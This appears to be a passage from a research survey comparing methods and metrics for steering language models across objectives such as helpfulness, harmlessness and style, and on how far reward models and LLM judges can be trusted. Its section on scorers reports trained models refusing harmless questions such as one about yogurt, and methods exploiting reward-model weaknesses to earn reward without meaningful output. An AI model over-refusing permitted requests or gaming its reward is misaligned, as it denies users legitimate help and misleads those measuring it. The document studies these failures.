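| RiC | 6.60 | 0.83 | 0.02 | 2.16 |
| Panacea | 7.72 | 0.77 | 0.32 | 1.25 |
| MAESTRO | 10.59 | 1.32 | 0.76 | 1.16 |

MAESTRO leads on all four metrics, and does so again for humor and helpfulness, with a hypervolume of 8.87, a weighted score of 1.51, a minimum of 1.08 and a gap of 1.11. Bone Soups is second there on hypervolume (6.98), weighted score (1.23) and minimum (0.67), while Panacea has the second-smallest gap (1.35).

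Adding the minimum to the gap in the table gives each method's score at the weights it serves best. For harmlessness and helpfulness, MAESTRO scores 1.92 by this measure, below Bone Soups (2.41), Rewarded Soups (2.33) and RiC (2.19). Bone Soups would therefore be the better choice for a user whose preferences match the weights it serves best. MAESTRO's advantage comes from the other weights, as expected of a method that focuses on the worst-served ones.

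The summarization task, which sets summary quality against faithfulness to the post, gives a much less tidy result.

| Method | Hypervolume | Weighted score | Minimum | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 0.92 | 0.33 | −0.27 | 1.96 |
| Bone Soups | 1.47 | 0.65 | −0.18 | 2.26 |
| RiC | 1.32 | 0.33 | −0.24 | 1.32 |
| Panacea | 0.79 | 0.67 | −0.62 | 3.14 |
| MAESTRO | 1.48 | 0.60 | −0.28 | 2.15 |

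Each metric has a different winner. Panacea has the best weighted score but the lowest hypervolume, the lowest minimum and the widest gap. At the weights where it does best, it scores 2.52, the highest of the five, so it probably does very well on one objective and poorly on the other. Such an outcome can raise the average weighted score while covering little area. For example, measured from (0, 0), an outcome of (3, 0.1) covers an area of 0.3, while an outcome of (1, 1) covers 1. A model that produced the same outcome at every setting would have an average weighted score of 1.55 in the first case and 1 in the second.

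MAESTRO's lead over Bone Soups in hypervolume on this task means little, because it is only 0.008 and MAESTRO's results have a standard deviation of 0.11 across seeds. The task also involves little trade-off, since the two summary scorers are nearly independent.

Some choices in the comparison may have disadvantaged the other methods. Lee and colleagues reimplemented Panacea because they found no code that would run in their setup. They also ran Bone Soups without its final step, because the published code tunes that step on data that overlaps with the training set. The most compute-intensive approach, which trains a separate model for every set of weights, appears only in their plots and not in the tables. They say MAESTRO matches or beats it there.

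Rewarded Soups may also score lower because it uses the user's weights directly as the proportions for merging models. On a safety task with different scorers, Kong and colleagues compared two ways of merging specialist models for a user who weights helpfulness and safety equally. Merging in equal proportions gave an average weighted score of 0.58, while choosing the best proportions for each prompt gave 0.65. A harmless question may allow a larger share of the helpful model, while a risky one needs more of the safe model. The 0.65 is an upper limit, because they picked the proportions after seeing the scores.

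### Compromises that weighted sums miss

Methods that maximize a weighted sum can miss good compromises on the Pareto front, which can leave the user much worse off. Suppose a model can achieve only three pairs of scores on two objectives: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45). With weight w on the first objective and 1 − w on the second, the weighted sums are w, 1 − w and 0.45. Either w or 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so no choice of weights selects the third outcome. A user who asks for an even balance gets a score of 1 on one objective and 0 on the other.

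Lee and colleagues note that evenly spaced weights can produce very unevenly spaced outcomes, a related problem known since the 1990s. Experiments by He and colleagues show this in a small game in which a fisherman can catch fish or gather wood. They trained agents on weighted sums of the two rewards, with between 10% and 90% of the weight on wood. One reward dominated, and the results did not follow the weights. This is probably because time spent fishing is time not spent gathering wood, so the front is nearly a straight line, and a weighted sum along a straight line is highest at one end. Their method adds a penalty when the two rewards stray too far from the requested weights, and its outcomes spread along the front as requested.

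Kong and colleagues use a different score, named after the mathematician Chebyshev (they spell it "Tchebyshev"), that can select compromises of this kind. It measures the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point,

T(w) = maxᵢ wᵢ(rᵢ* − rᵢ),

where rᵢ is the outcome's score on objective i and rᵢ* is the best score that any model can reach on that objective alone. Lower is better. With an ideal point of (1, 1) and equal weights, the two extreme outcomes each have a shortfall of 0.5, while the compromise has 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.275. The compromise wins whenever the weight on A is between about 35% and 65%.

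With (0.9, 0.9) as the ideal point, the average shortfall is 0.05 for P and 0.17 for Q, so P does better on this metric, as it does on the weighted score. On Kong and colleagues' safety task, their method has an average shortfall of 0.14 and a weighted score of 0.78. Both are the best results among the methods that can adapt to new weights without retraining.

One defense of weighted sums is that a model could mix strategies. If it answered half of all prompts in the style of (1, 0) and the other half in the style of (0, 1), its average would be (0.5, 0.5), which beats the compromise on both objectives. Lee and colleagues note that weighted sums would reach the whole front if a model could mix its strategies freely, though they call such mixing an idealization for any single model.

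But the mixture is better only on average. Each answer would ignore one of the user's two wishes, and someone who had asked for an even balance would probably prefer the consistent compromise. A metric can detect this only if it uses the scores of individual responses rather than their averages.

### Several wishes for one response

The judge for the Multifaceted test set scores each response separately on its four written preferences, so Luo and colleagues can report the share of responses that score at least 3 out of 5 on all four. They also calculate each response's average and lowest scores, and report the mean of each over all responses.

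A response meets all the wishes exactly when its worst score is at least 3. A response with scores of 5, 5, 5 and 2 therefore falls short despite its average of 4.25, while one with four scores of 3 meets them all with an average of 3. The average favors the uneven response, and both the worst score and the share of responses that meet all the wishes favor the even one. Raising a score from 2 to 3 can change that share, but increases above 3 have no effect on it.

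Luo and colleagues compare several methods that require no training. The plain preference prompt lists the four preferences. OPAD shifts the model's word choices toward the combined list as it generates text. Their own method, MATO, tracks each preference separately and gives more weight to any that the response seems to reflect too little. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, with GPT-4o as the judge.

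| Method | All wishes met | Average score | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preferences given | 0.43 | 3.66 | 2.34 |
| Preference prompt | 0.70 | 4.19 | 3.23 |
| OPAD | 0.74 | 4.28 | 3.39 |
| MATO | 0.75 | 4.30 | 3.42 |

Listing the wishes in the prompt raises the share of responses that meet them all by 27 percentage points, which is most of the improvement. MATO adds another 5 points, or about 47 of the 945 queries, which is probably more than chance. Its lead over OPAD is about nine queries, which could easily be chance.

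In the top row, a model that was not given the preferences still met all four in 43% of its responses. This would be very unlikely if the preferences often conflicted with each other or with a good general answer. The result is not surprising, because GPT-4 Turbo wrote each set of preferences to suit one question.

Smaller models benefit less from the prompt. For Qwen3-0.6B, the share rises from 0.14 to 0.19 with the preference prompt and to 0.27 with MATO, so most of the gain comes from MATO's extra steps during writing. Linear Alignment steers a model by comparing its output with and without the wishes. On Llama-3.2-1B, its ranking against the preference prompt depends on the metric. Its average score is lower (2.78 compared with 3.07), but it meets all the wishes in more responses (37% compared with 31%).

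Luo and colleagues also tested sets of two to ten randomly sampled wishes. The preference prompt's average score fell from 4.31 with two wishes to 2.97 with ten, and MATO's fell from 4.33 to 3.15. Random sampling can combine contradictory wishes, so part of the decline may come from requests that no response could satisfy. The share of responses that meet every wish should fall even faster as wishes are added. If a model met each wish 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would meet all of four wishes 66% of the time and all of ten 35% of the time.

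None of the three metrics measures whether the response does what the user asked. In one test query, the user asks for a sentence that uses the words "bench", "kid", "line", "ride" and "sit". The wishes include vivid imagery and a real-world scenario. MATO's response begins "The bench kid line ride sit", which repeats the list and makes no sense as a sentence, and then describes children gathering around benches and riding bicycles. The judge still gave it scores of 4, 5, 3 and 4, so it counts as meeting every wish.

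Luo and colleagues had GPT-4o separately score how helpful responses were for the original request. For Qwen3-8B, MATO averaged 4.33 and the preference prompt 4.28, so the better personalization scores did not generally come with lower helpfulness.

### Comparisons that fail across papers

When Luo and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge the same methods instead of GPT-4o, the methods' ranking changed little. For Qwen3-8B, MATO still came first or tied for first on every metric. But the share of its responses that met all the wishes fell from 0.75 to 0.51, its average score from 4.30 to 3.70, and its worst score from 3.42 to 2.61. With the preference prompt, the share that met all the wishes fell from 0.70 to 0.47. A reader who compared MATO's share under Claude with the preference prompt's share under GPT-4o would wrongly conclude that MATO was far worse.

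The same problem affects results on BeaverTails. Both Lee's and Kong's teams test Rewarded Soups on Llama 2 7B, but their hypervolumes can't be compared. Lee and colleagues use GPT-2 reward models and unscaled scores, and report a hypervolume of 8.79 for Rewarded Soups. Kong and colleagues use the Beaver reward and cost models, rescale each objective to run from 0 to 1, and place the reference point at −0.1 on each, so no method can score above 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21.

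Tan and colleagues list the same GPT-2 reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness as Lee and colleagues. But the two teams' hypervolumes can't be compared, because each team derives its reference point from its own set of methods. Tan's team also starts from Llama 3.1 instead of Llama 2, so a better result could come from the starting model.

Percentage differences in hypervolume also depend on the reference point. P's hypervolume is 2% lower than Q's when measured from (0, 0), 13% higher from (−0.5, −0.5) and 6% higher from (−5, −5). Tan and colleagues report that their method, which sometimes lets one objective get worse during training if the others gain enough, has a hypervolume on BeaverTails about 32% higher than RiC's. That gain may be no larger than a 10% gain in a paper that uses a different reference point.

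Weighted scores from two papers are comparable only if both papers use the same scorers, scale and grid of weights. Comparing minimum scores or gaps between scores also requires the same zero point. Comparing the share of responses that meet every wish requires the same judge, passing score and number of wishes. Few pairs of papers meet these conditions. Tan and colleagues list the lack of a standard evaluation method among the main limitations of their field.

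If papers published each method's average scores at every setting, along with the exact scorers, anyone could recompute hypervolume, IGD and the weighted scores from a common reference point, front and grid. When two papers use different scorers, someone would still have to score the original responses again, because no rescaling can turn a GPT-2 harmlessness score into a Beaver cost.

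## Scoring steerability

Most steerability tests vary the weights on two objectives from one extreme to the other and measure whether the scores on those objectives change accordingly. Some newer tests instead set a target, such as a slightly more formal version of a text, and measure how close the output comes to it.

### Range, reversals and non-dominated settings

Karouzos and Aletras test models at the usual eleven weights and report three measures of how the average scores respond:

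- The score range, which they call the span, is the highest average score for an objective minus the lowest.
- A reversal is a step at which an objective's weight rises but its average score falls. Eleven settings give ten steps, so each objective can have up to ten reversals.
- The non-dominated count is the number of distinct outcomes that none of the model's other outcomes dominates.

Model P from the previous section has a range of 0.7 on both objectives, no reversals, and three non-dominated outcomes out of three. Model Q, which ignores the weights, has a range of 0 and only one distinct outcome. It also has no reversals, because its scores never change. If P gave its two extreme outcomes to the wrong users, its range and non-dominated count would stay the same, but both objectives would reverse at every step.

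Random variation produces reversals too. If a model's eleven scores came in random order, each objective would have five reversals on average.

### Trained adapters compared with weights in the prompt

The method that Karouzos and Aletras propose, LambdaMix, trains a small set of added parameters, called an adapter, for each objective. It then mixes the adapters in proportion to the user's weights. They compared it with several other methods, including these four:

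- Prompt conditioning trains a model on prompts that end with the weights.
- MOC, the method that He and colleagues tried on the fishing game, also puts the weights in the prompt.
- Panacea, which Lee and colleagues also tested, builds the weights into its added parameters.
- HoE trains one adapter per objective and then a router that chooses among these adapters and a merged version of them.

These are the results for Qwen3.5-9B on helpfulness and harmlessness, with the helpfulness figure first in the reversals column.

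| Method | Helpfulness range | Harmlessness range | Reversals | Non-dominated | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LambdaMix | 1.93 | 1.98 | 1, 0 | 10 of 11 | 0.87 |
| Prompt conditioning | 0.30 | 0.38 | 3, 2 | 5 of 11 | 0.78 |
| HoE | 0.82 | 0.74 | 5, 3 | 2 of 11 | 0.76 |
| MOC | 0.19 | 0.15 | 6, 4 | 2 of 11 | 0.71 |
| Panacea | 0.16 | 0.12 | 5, 5 | 3 of 11 | 0.69 |

LambdaMix has by far the widest ranges, and its scores nearly always move in the requested direction. Panacea and MOC have about as many reversals as a random order would produce. Prompt conditioning responds weakly to the weights, but the response is unlikely to be due to chance, since a random order would give an objective two or fewer reversals less than 1% of the time. HoE's helpfulness range is almost three times as wide as prompt conditioning's, but half of its helpfulness steps are reversals.

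Karouzos and Aletras calculate hypervolume using a scale from −9 to 9 for both scores. LambdaMix changes helpfulness by 11% of that scale, while prompt conditioning changes it by less than 2%. These scores don't measure whether readers would notice either change.

The ranking is different on Olmo 3 7B, where HoE has a higher hypervolume than LambdaMix (0.784 compared with 0.763) and wider ranges (6.11 and 6.64 compared with 3.74 and 4.94), with a single reversal. HoE also has the higher hypervolume on this model in the task that combines maths problems with format rules. Olmo started from much lower scores than the Qwen models, which left more room for its scores to change in either direction. However, HoE requires more training. On Qwen3.5-9B, it needed three stages and 96,000 responses, while LambdaMix needed one stage and 32,000.

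### When a wide range means little

On Qwen3-4B, task arithmetic has the widest helpfulness range but gives users almost no useful choice. The method adds the parameter changes learned for each objective in adjustable amounts. Karouzos and Aletras tried 25 combinations of these amounts and found a helpfulness range of 1.99, compared with 0.79 for LambdaMix, but one outcome dominated all the others. Setting both amounts to zero gives back the untrained model, so the range probably reflects the amount of training more than the balance between objectives.

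A similar problem appears in the maths task on Qwen3.6-27B. HoE's accuracy varies by 77 percentage points across the settings and LambdaMix's by 48, but HoE's range is wider only because it extends to lower accuracies. HoE also has a lower hypervolume than LambdaMix.

Hypervolume has the opposite weakness, because it can be high for a model that barely responds to the weights. As a control, Karouzos and Aletras trained a version of LambdaMix on Qwen3.5-9B only at equal weights and tested it at all eleven settings. Its ranges were just 0.12 and 0.17, but its hypervolume of 0.82 was higher than that of every competing method, including HoE and prompt conditioning.

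The number of reversals can also be misleading. In the task of rewriting comments to hide a personal detail, one version of LambdaMix on Qwen3.6-27B had no reversals, but five of its eleven settings gave identical scores. Another version had three reversals in the score for hiding the detail, but it gave eleven different outcomes and a higher hypervolume. Any fall larger than a millionth of a point counts as a reversal, so the judge's verdict on a single comment can cause one.

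### The order and spacing of the outcomes

Reversals compare only neighboring settings. He and colleagues use Kendall's tau, which compares every pair of settings. If C pairs of outcomes are in the requested order and D pairs are in the opposite order, then for n settings,

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2).

A value of 1 means all the outcomes are in the requested order. When outcomes have two scores, He and colleagues order them by their angle from a fixed reference point. They measure spread separately, as the average distance between pairs of outcomes.

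In the test of humor against helpfulness, three of the four methods have a τ of 1.00, so τ can't separate them. RiC scores 0.78, which means 6 of its 55 pairs are in the wrong order. The tied methods differ greatly on other measures. MOC has a hypervolume of 14.2 and an average distance of 1.44, while Rewarded Soups has 6.1 and 1.01.

The third method with a perfect score trains a separate model for each weight, and He and colleagues tested it at only five weights. Five outcomes would fall into the right order by chance once in 120 tries, and eleven only once in about 40 million, so the same τ can be much weaker evidence when fewer weights are tested.

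MOC has a perfect order here but ten reversals in the table above. Karouzos and Aletras adapted MOC to their own training algorithm and used a newer model and different scorers. Any of these changes may explain the conflicting results, but they show that a method can lose its steerability when someone else reimplements it.

He and colleagues also tested MOC on weights it had not seen in training and found no obvious decline. This test is useful because a model could learn a separate style of answer for each of the eleven training weights without generalizing to others.

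### Strong scores with uneven control

Luo and colleagues ran a smaller sweep on HH-RLHF prompts, moving the weight from helpfulness to humor in steps of 20%. Writing the weights into an ordinary prompt, without any training, produced high scores but unevenly spaced outcomes. OPAD, which strengthens the effect of such a prompt, had the same problem. Three methods that require training produced smooth, evenly spread fronts with lower scores overall.

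Luo and colleagues suggest that putting every preference in a single prompt makes it hard for a model to distinguish their relative importance. Their method, MATO, tracks each preference separately. It achieved a better Pareto front than the other training-free methods, but took about three times as long per token as an ordinary trained model.

They judged the spacing from a plot and did not report ranges or reversals, so the size of the difference is unclear. Karouzos and Aletras also found that prompts gave weak control, even after training. But a prompt can work, as in the hunting example, where the model that Lee and colleagues trained to follow written weights switched from listing animals to refusing.

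Weight sweeps can show that scores move in the right direction, but not whether the score at each weight is correct, because nobody has defined how helpful an answer should be at a weight of, say, 70%. A model could make nearly all of its change between 90% and 100% without any reversals in its scores.

### Error, miscalibration and side effects

Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, avoid this problem by giving the model a text to rewrite and a definite target. They represent each text as a point whose coordinates measure attributes such as reading difficulty and formality, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If z₀ is the source text, z* the target and ẑ the model's output, the steering error is the distance between the output and the target:

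steering error = ‖z* − ẑ‖.

They then split this error into a part along the requested direction, e∥, and a part at right angles to it, e⊥:

miscalibration = |e∥| / ‖z* − z₀‖

orthogonality = |e⊥| / ‖ẑ − z₀‖.

Miscalibration measures how far the output overshoots or falls short of the requested change, as a share of that change. Orthogonality measures side effects, as a share of the change the model made. Zero is the best value for all three.

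Suppose a user wants a text to be harder to read but no more formal. Each text has a score for reading difficulty and a score for formality, in that order. The source is at (0.3, 0.5), the target is at (0.7, 0.5), and the model's output is at (0.6, 0.8).

- The output misses the target by 0.1 in difficulty and 0.3 in formality, so the steering error is √(0.1² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.32.
- The requested change was 0.4 and the output falls short by 0.1, so miscalibration is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25.
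- The unwanted change was 0.3 and the total movement was √(0.3² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.42, so orthogonality is 0.3/0.42 ≈ 0.71.

A user asked the model to raise a text from a US grade level of about 5.8 to 9.9 on Chang and colleagues' scale. The model reached 8.9, which many users would accept, but it also made the text much more formal.

Orthogonality is the sine of the angle between the requested change and the actual change. A value of 0.71 means the output moved in a direction 45 degrees away from the request.

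### 2,048 requests to rewrite a text

Chang and colleagues chose 64 source texts from news articles, Reddit posts, novels and summaries of TV episodes, and gave each one 32 goals. They used four attributes, each measured by a formula: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. The formula for reading difficulty uses the number of words per sentence and syllables per word, and the one for formality uses the mix of parts of speech.

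Every goal changes three attributes and leaves the fourth alone. The prompt describes the goal in words, using "slightly" for changes below 0.2 and "much" for changes above 0.5. Since these words are imprecise, Chang and colleagues sort the changes into the same bands before calculating the scores. In the worked example, the requested change of 0.4 and the actual change of 0.3 would fall in the same band, so the shortfall would disappear and only the side effect would remain.

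The benchmark samples its goals evenly instead of copying them from chat logs. People often ask for a text to be longer and more formal, but seldom for it to be shorter and more formal. A benchmark based on common requests could miss a model's difficulty with the rarer combination.

Llama 3.3 70B had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for goals chosen at random. Its median orthogonality was 0.718, the lowest of any model. A move in a random direction through four dimensions would typically score about 0.91, so even the best model's changes were only moderately aligned with the requested direction. Larger models made changes closer to the requested size, but side effects remained severe in every model family tested, including GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen.

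Some attributes tended to change together. When a prompt asked for a harder text and didn't mention formality, Llama 3.3 usually also made the text more formal. Its median error was 0.404 when the prompt asked it to move both attributes in the same direction and 0.535 when the prompt asked for opposite directions. These formulas allow a text to be harder but less formal, for instance if it has long, chatty sentences, but models seldom write that way unless prompted.

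### Prompts, repeated attempts and training

More detailed prompts mostly affected the size of the change. For Llama 3.1 8B, median miscalibration fell from 0.667 to 0.444 when the prompt gave specific editing instructions and no longer told the model to leave everything else alone. Orthogonality stayed high with every prompt.

Best-of-N sampling, which here keeps the version closest to the target, helped more. With four attempts, the small Llama model reached a median error of 0.404, better than GPT-4.1's 0.429 on a single attempt. The small model can therefore produce good rewrites, but it rarely does. Each further doubling of N reduced the error by at most 0.031, and the method needs a formula to identify the best version.

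Chang and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train the same model on reading difficulty and formality. Each training request named one of the two attributes. These are average scores on new texts with requests of the same kind.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Before training, best of 128 attempts | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
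| Trained to reduce steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
| Trained to reduce miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained to reduce orthogonality only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

Training on the full steering error worked better than choosing from 128 attempts. It didn't reduce side effects, but the low orthogonality before training is misleading because the untrained model copied the source text word for word in 13% of cases, which avoids side effects by ignoring the request. After training, it no longer did this. The last row is a more extreme case of the same problem, with almost no side effects but the worst steering error in the table.

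Chang and colleagues also report that training made the two attributes easier to control independently. When prompts asked for changes to both, the gap in orthogonality between opposite and matching changes shrank from 0.114 to 0.005. But the gap shrank mainly because side effects on matching requests grew from 0.216 to 0.322, while those on opposite requests barely fell, from 0.330 to 0.317.

The trained model's rewrites include both successes and failures. When asked to make a text more formal and easier to read, it used longer words but cut the average sentence from 22.5 words to 12.5. When asked to make another text less formal, it changed "thrust into the limelight" to "totally getting roasted" and added filler phrases. The average sentence grew from 23 words to 33, and the reading level estimated by the formula rose from grade 9.9 to 12.6, although some readers would probably find the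 new version easier.

### Newer models still miss

The newest models in that study date from the spring of 2025. In *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation*, Zhou, Siddeeq and colleagues (2026) asked newer models to write passages at five reading levels. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash wrote at the requested level 32% of the time, and Grok 4.1 Fast 21%. A model that always wrote at the same level would succeed about 20% of the time. Length was off by only 7% to 12%, but the system helped by requesting extra words at the easier levels and retrying when a passage was too short or too long.

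Zhou and colleagues then added a loop in which a program measures the reading level, prompts the model for small edits and keeps those that move the text closer to the target level. The loop also rejects edits that lose too many names, numbers or keywords. Between 92.5% and 98.8% of passages reached the requested band, usually within two rounds. However, these tests started from existing passages, and the same formula was used to guide the edits and score the results. Like best-of-N sampling, the loop shows that models can hit a target when a program can measure it.

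Side effects persist in newer models. Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents*, asked eight models, including GPT-5-mini and Qwen3.5, to adopt one of 13 styles. A language-model judge compared each response with a neutral one of similar length on all 13 styles. If a request had no effect on another style, the judge would choose the styled response half the time. The actual rate differed from 50% by an average of 16.6 percentage points. In everyday conversation, asking for a friendly response made it seem less professional in six of the eight models.

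Some of these shifts are harmless. Someone who asks for an expert answer will seldom mind if it is also more informative. But the shifts that matter are hard to undo. Cho and colleagues tried four remedies, including extra instructions and fine-tuning, and these often weakened the style the user had requested.

Another way to control intensity is to adjust the model's internal activations. *Persona Dosing* (2026) does this for seven personality traits, with four target levels for each. When the targets for sycophancy were 20, 40, 60 and 80, Qwen's average scores were 12.9, 37.1, 56.3 and 80.5. Across all traits, the average error was 4.7 to 6.2 points, depending on the model, excluding targets that the method could not reach in calibration. Gemma had the lowest error but could reach only 14 of 28 targets, while Llama could reach 22.

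*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) found that control worsened as the requested behavior became more specific, at least when each prompt asked for only one behavior.

### What users must supply and what the tests miss

Users who set weights specify how much each objective matters without knowing what answer will result, while users who set targets describe the result they want. Describing the result is natural when someone wants an email to be a little shorter, but harder when there is no answer yet. One possible solution is to start with an ordinary answer, like Cho and colleagues' neutral responses, and let users ask for a friendlier or more formal version.

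Words such as "slightly" are easier to supply than numbers, but people and models may not agree on what they mean. *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (2026) measures how Claude Haiku converts ten such words into numbers, and identifies the lack of a comparison with people as its most pressing gap. Without that comparison, a large miscalibration score may partly reflect a reasonable difference in interpretation.

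The two kinds of test also miss different failures. A weight sweep usually records only the two objectives in the trade-off. If a model becomes more harmless by giving shorter and vaguer answers, the sweep will show successful steering unless the helpfulness score also falls. Chang and colleagues' method would detect the change in length if length was one of the measured attributes, but it would count that change as much as any other error, even if the user didn't mind.

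Targets are less suitable for objectives that truly conflict. Chang and colleagues assume that every target can be reached, which is reasonable for length and formality. But if a user asked for complete bomb-making instructions that were also completely harmless, the steering error would be large no matter how well the model behaved. A weight sweep avoids this problem because the model only has to find the best available compromise. *Persona Dosing* addresses it by separately reporting how many targets the method can reach.

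For some decisions, researchers can check whether a model applies the user's weights correctly. Suppose a doctor says that missing a disease is nine times as bad as treating a healthy patient. Treatment is then better whenever the probability of disease is above 10%. A model that estimates the probability at 20% and still advises against treatment has not adopted the doctor's priorities, even if it says it has. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, used this kind of reasoning in four areas of medical diagnosis. They asked models for both probabilities and decisions, then inferred the weights that best explained the decisions. Many models were fairly consistent, but they had significant weaknesses in adopting the weights a user specified.

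## How far the automatic scorers can be trusted

Reward models and language-model judges produced most of the scores in this report. Xie and colleagues' 2025 survey found that most evaluations of personalized alignment use either fixed rules or a judge prompted with a persona, so they simulate users' satisfaction instead of measuring it. Rules such as reading-level formulas at least make the same mistakes every time. Reward models' and judges' mistakes are harder to find, and training can make a reward model's worse.

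### Scores from unseen reward models

Researchers often test a method with the same reward models they used to train it. This gives every method the same target, but it inflates the scores. Suppose a reward model's score is an answer's true quality plus an unrelated error, each with a standard deviation of 1. The best-scoring of 16 sampled answers will then score about 2.5 above average. Half of that is quality and half is error, so a second reward model with unrelated errors would score the same answer only about 1.25 above average. Training on a reward model favors answers it overrates in much the same way.

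Lee and colleagues ran this kind of check on harmlessness and helpfulness. They rescored each method's existing responses with new reward models, one per objective, that no method had used in training. Their own method, MAESTRO, still had the outermost Pareto front on both HH-RLHF and BeaverTails. The front for Rewards-in-Context (RiC) fell well inside those of the methods trained with reinforcement learning.

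They blame the way RiC is trained. Because its prompts specify target scores, the model may learn to produce what those reward models score highly rather than the qualities they are meant to measure. This is plausible, but the other methods maximize the same scores directly, so one might have expected their results to drop at least as much. The penalty for drifting from the starting model may have prevented this. RiC already had the lowest hypervolume of the five methods on BeaverTails before the re-scoring, and the new scorers widened the gap. Lee and colleagues show the new fronts only as plots, so it is hard to tell how much of MAESTRO's lead remained.

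### Refusing to talk about yogurt

The re-scoring also exposed a fault in the original harmlessness scorer used for training. On HH-RLHF, when most of the weight was on harmlessness, the trained models refused harmless questions such as "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?" The original scorer rewarded these refusals, while the new one penalized them. Under the new scorers, in the harmlessness-heavy half of every method's front, putting more weight on harmlessness made the models both less harmless and less helpful.

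Judged by the original scorer alone, the refusals would have looked like success, because harmlessness rose and helpfulness fell, as expected in a trade-off. Some of the strong conflict that Lee and colleagues measured on HH-RLHF may therefore come from the scorer.

Lee and colleagues consider BeaverTails the cleaner comparison because its prompts are harmful and refusal is the correct response, so both harmlessness scorers should reward the same refusals. This makes BeaverTails reasonable for checking whether the ranking of methods depends on the scorer, but poor for checking whether a method refuses too much, which requires harmless questions. Some of its prompts, such as the question about hunting, are also less harmful than Lee and colleagues assume.

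A second scorer helps only where its errors differ from the first one's. If both had been trained on comparisons that usually favored the refusal, both would probably have scored a refusal to discuss yogurt favorably.

### Old scorers for new models

Researchers still use small, old reward models. In 2026, Luo and colleagues used a GPT-2 reward model to score the helpfulness of answers from Qwen3-8B, a model released in 2025. Lee and colleagues had used the same reward model in training. The reward model learned from comparisons between replies that Anthropic's models wrote in 2022 or earlier. Many of Qwen3-8B's answers are probably better than both replies in a typical training pair, so the reward model has had little training in comparing answers of that quality.

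GPT-2 can also process only 1,024 tokens at once, including the prompt. Answers cut off at 128 tokens fit easily, but a current model would often write much longer ones, and with that cutoff the test doesn't measure most of what the model can do.

Comparisons between methods are safer when all of them start from the same language model, because the scorer's limits affect them all. A higher score from the GPT-2 reward model for Qwen3 than for Llama 2 would be weak evidence that Qwen3 is more helpful, and a small difference between two current models would be even weaker evidence. Even with a shared starting model, methods trained on these reward models can have an advantage. Luo and colleagues found that such methods were more prone to exploit the reward models' weaknesses, earning reward without writing anything meaningful. Their own method, MATO, involves no training, so it has no prior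 exposure to the GPT-2 scorer.

Newer scorers can also disagree with each other. In *Persona-judge*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced a method in which a model drafts words based on one preference and accepts or rejects them based on another. They scored 12 methods, including two versions of their own, on prompts from P-Soups. For each objective they used two reward models, one of which was ArmoRM, the 19-output model described earlier. They also reported how often GPT-4 judged each method the winner. These are some of the results for helpfulness.

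| Method | ArmoRM | Second reward model | GPT-4 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate model for each set of weights (MORLHF) | 0.31 | 0.91 | 14% |
| Personalized Soups | 0.38 | −0.72 | 72% |
| MetaAligner | 0.55 | 1.39 | 66% |
| Persona-judge | 0.63 | 1.29 | 84% |

The second reward model ranks Personalized Soups last of the 12 methods, while GPT-4 ranks it joint fourth. Over all 12, the rank correlation between the two scorers is 0.48 for helpfulness and 0.03, or almost none, for harmlessness. The win rates are all even numbers, as they would be with P-Soups' 50 test prompts, and gaps of ten points could easily be chance, but the gap between 14% and 72% is too large to be. At least one of the scorers must be measuring something other than what people mean by the objective, but the scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

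### Can a judge choose for someone else?

In personalized alignment, researchers often ask a language model judge to choose as a particular person would. Dong, Hu and Collier (2024), in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, tested this practice by giving the judge a person's profile, a question and two responses, then comparing its choice with that person's own. GPT-4 matched the person's choice on 73% of PRISM pairs, 64% of OpinionQA questions, and 59% of a set of people's reactions to distressing news articles.

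The judge reached 95% on a set based on Reddit posts, but in that set one response plainly reflected something in the profile. If a profile mentions outdoor activities and one response is "I love hiking", the judge can choose correctly just by matching the response to the profile.

The 73% on PRISM is weak evidence that GPT-4 can judge on behalf of a particular person. When Dong and colleagues cut the profile down to the person's religion, GPT-4 was still right on 73% of pairs. They explain that one response was often so much better than the other that the choice was obvious whoever was asking. On OpinionQA, where neither option is better in general, the full profile raised agreement from 59% to 63%.

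People did about as well as GPT-4 with the same profiles. On 300 OpinionQA questions, the majority vote of three crowdworkers matched the actual respondent 63% of the time, compared with 62% for GPT-4. The profiles therefore seem to be a large part of the problem. Dong and colleagues point out that knowing someone is a doctor gives little idea of what they like to drink.

Later studies gave judges more information about the user. Ryan and colleagues supplied a persona and some of the user's past choices, and Kirk and colleagues supplied each participant's demographics, values and written constitution.

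He, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONAJUDGE*, which is unrelated to the Persona-judge method, collected the most detailed information. They had 32 trained annotators judge HH-RLHF pairs, with "neutral" as a third option. Each annotator then watched a replay of their session and explained their choices aloud. The automatic judge received up to eight of the annotator's past judgments, with or without these explanations. The table shows the setting He and colleagues recommend, which uses eight judgments with explanations.

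| Study | Judge and task | Chance | Little or no information about the person | With the person's information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | GPT-4, PRISM pairs | 50% | 73% | 73% |
| Ryan and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B, filtered PRISM pairs | 50% | 54% | 57% |
| He and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, helpfulness | 33% | 50% | 56% |
| He and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, harmlessness | 33% | 48% | 58% |
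| Kirk and colleagues | GPT-4o, favorite of four conversations | 25% | – | 40% |

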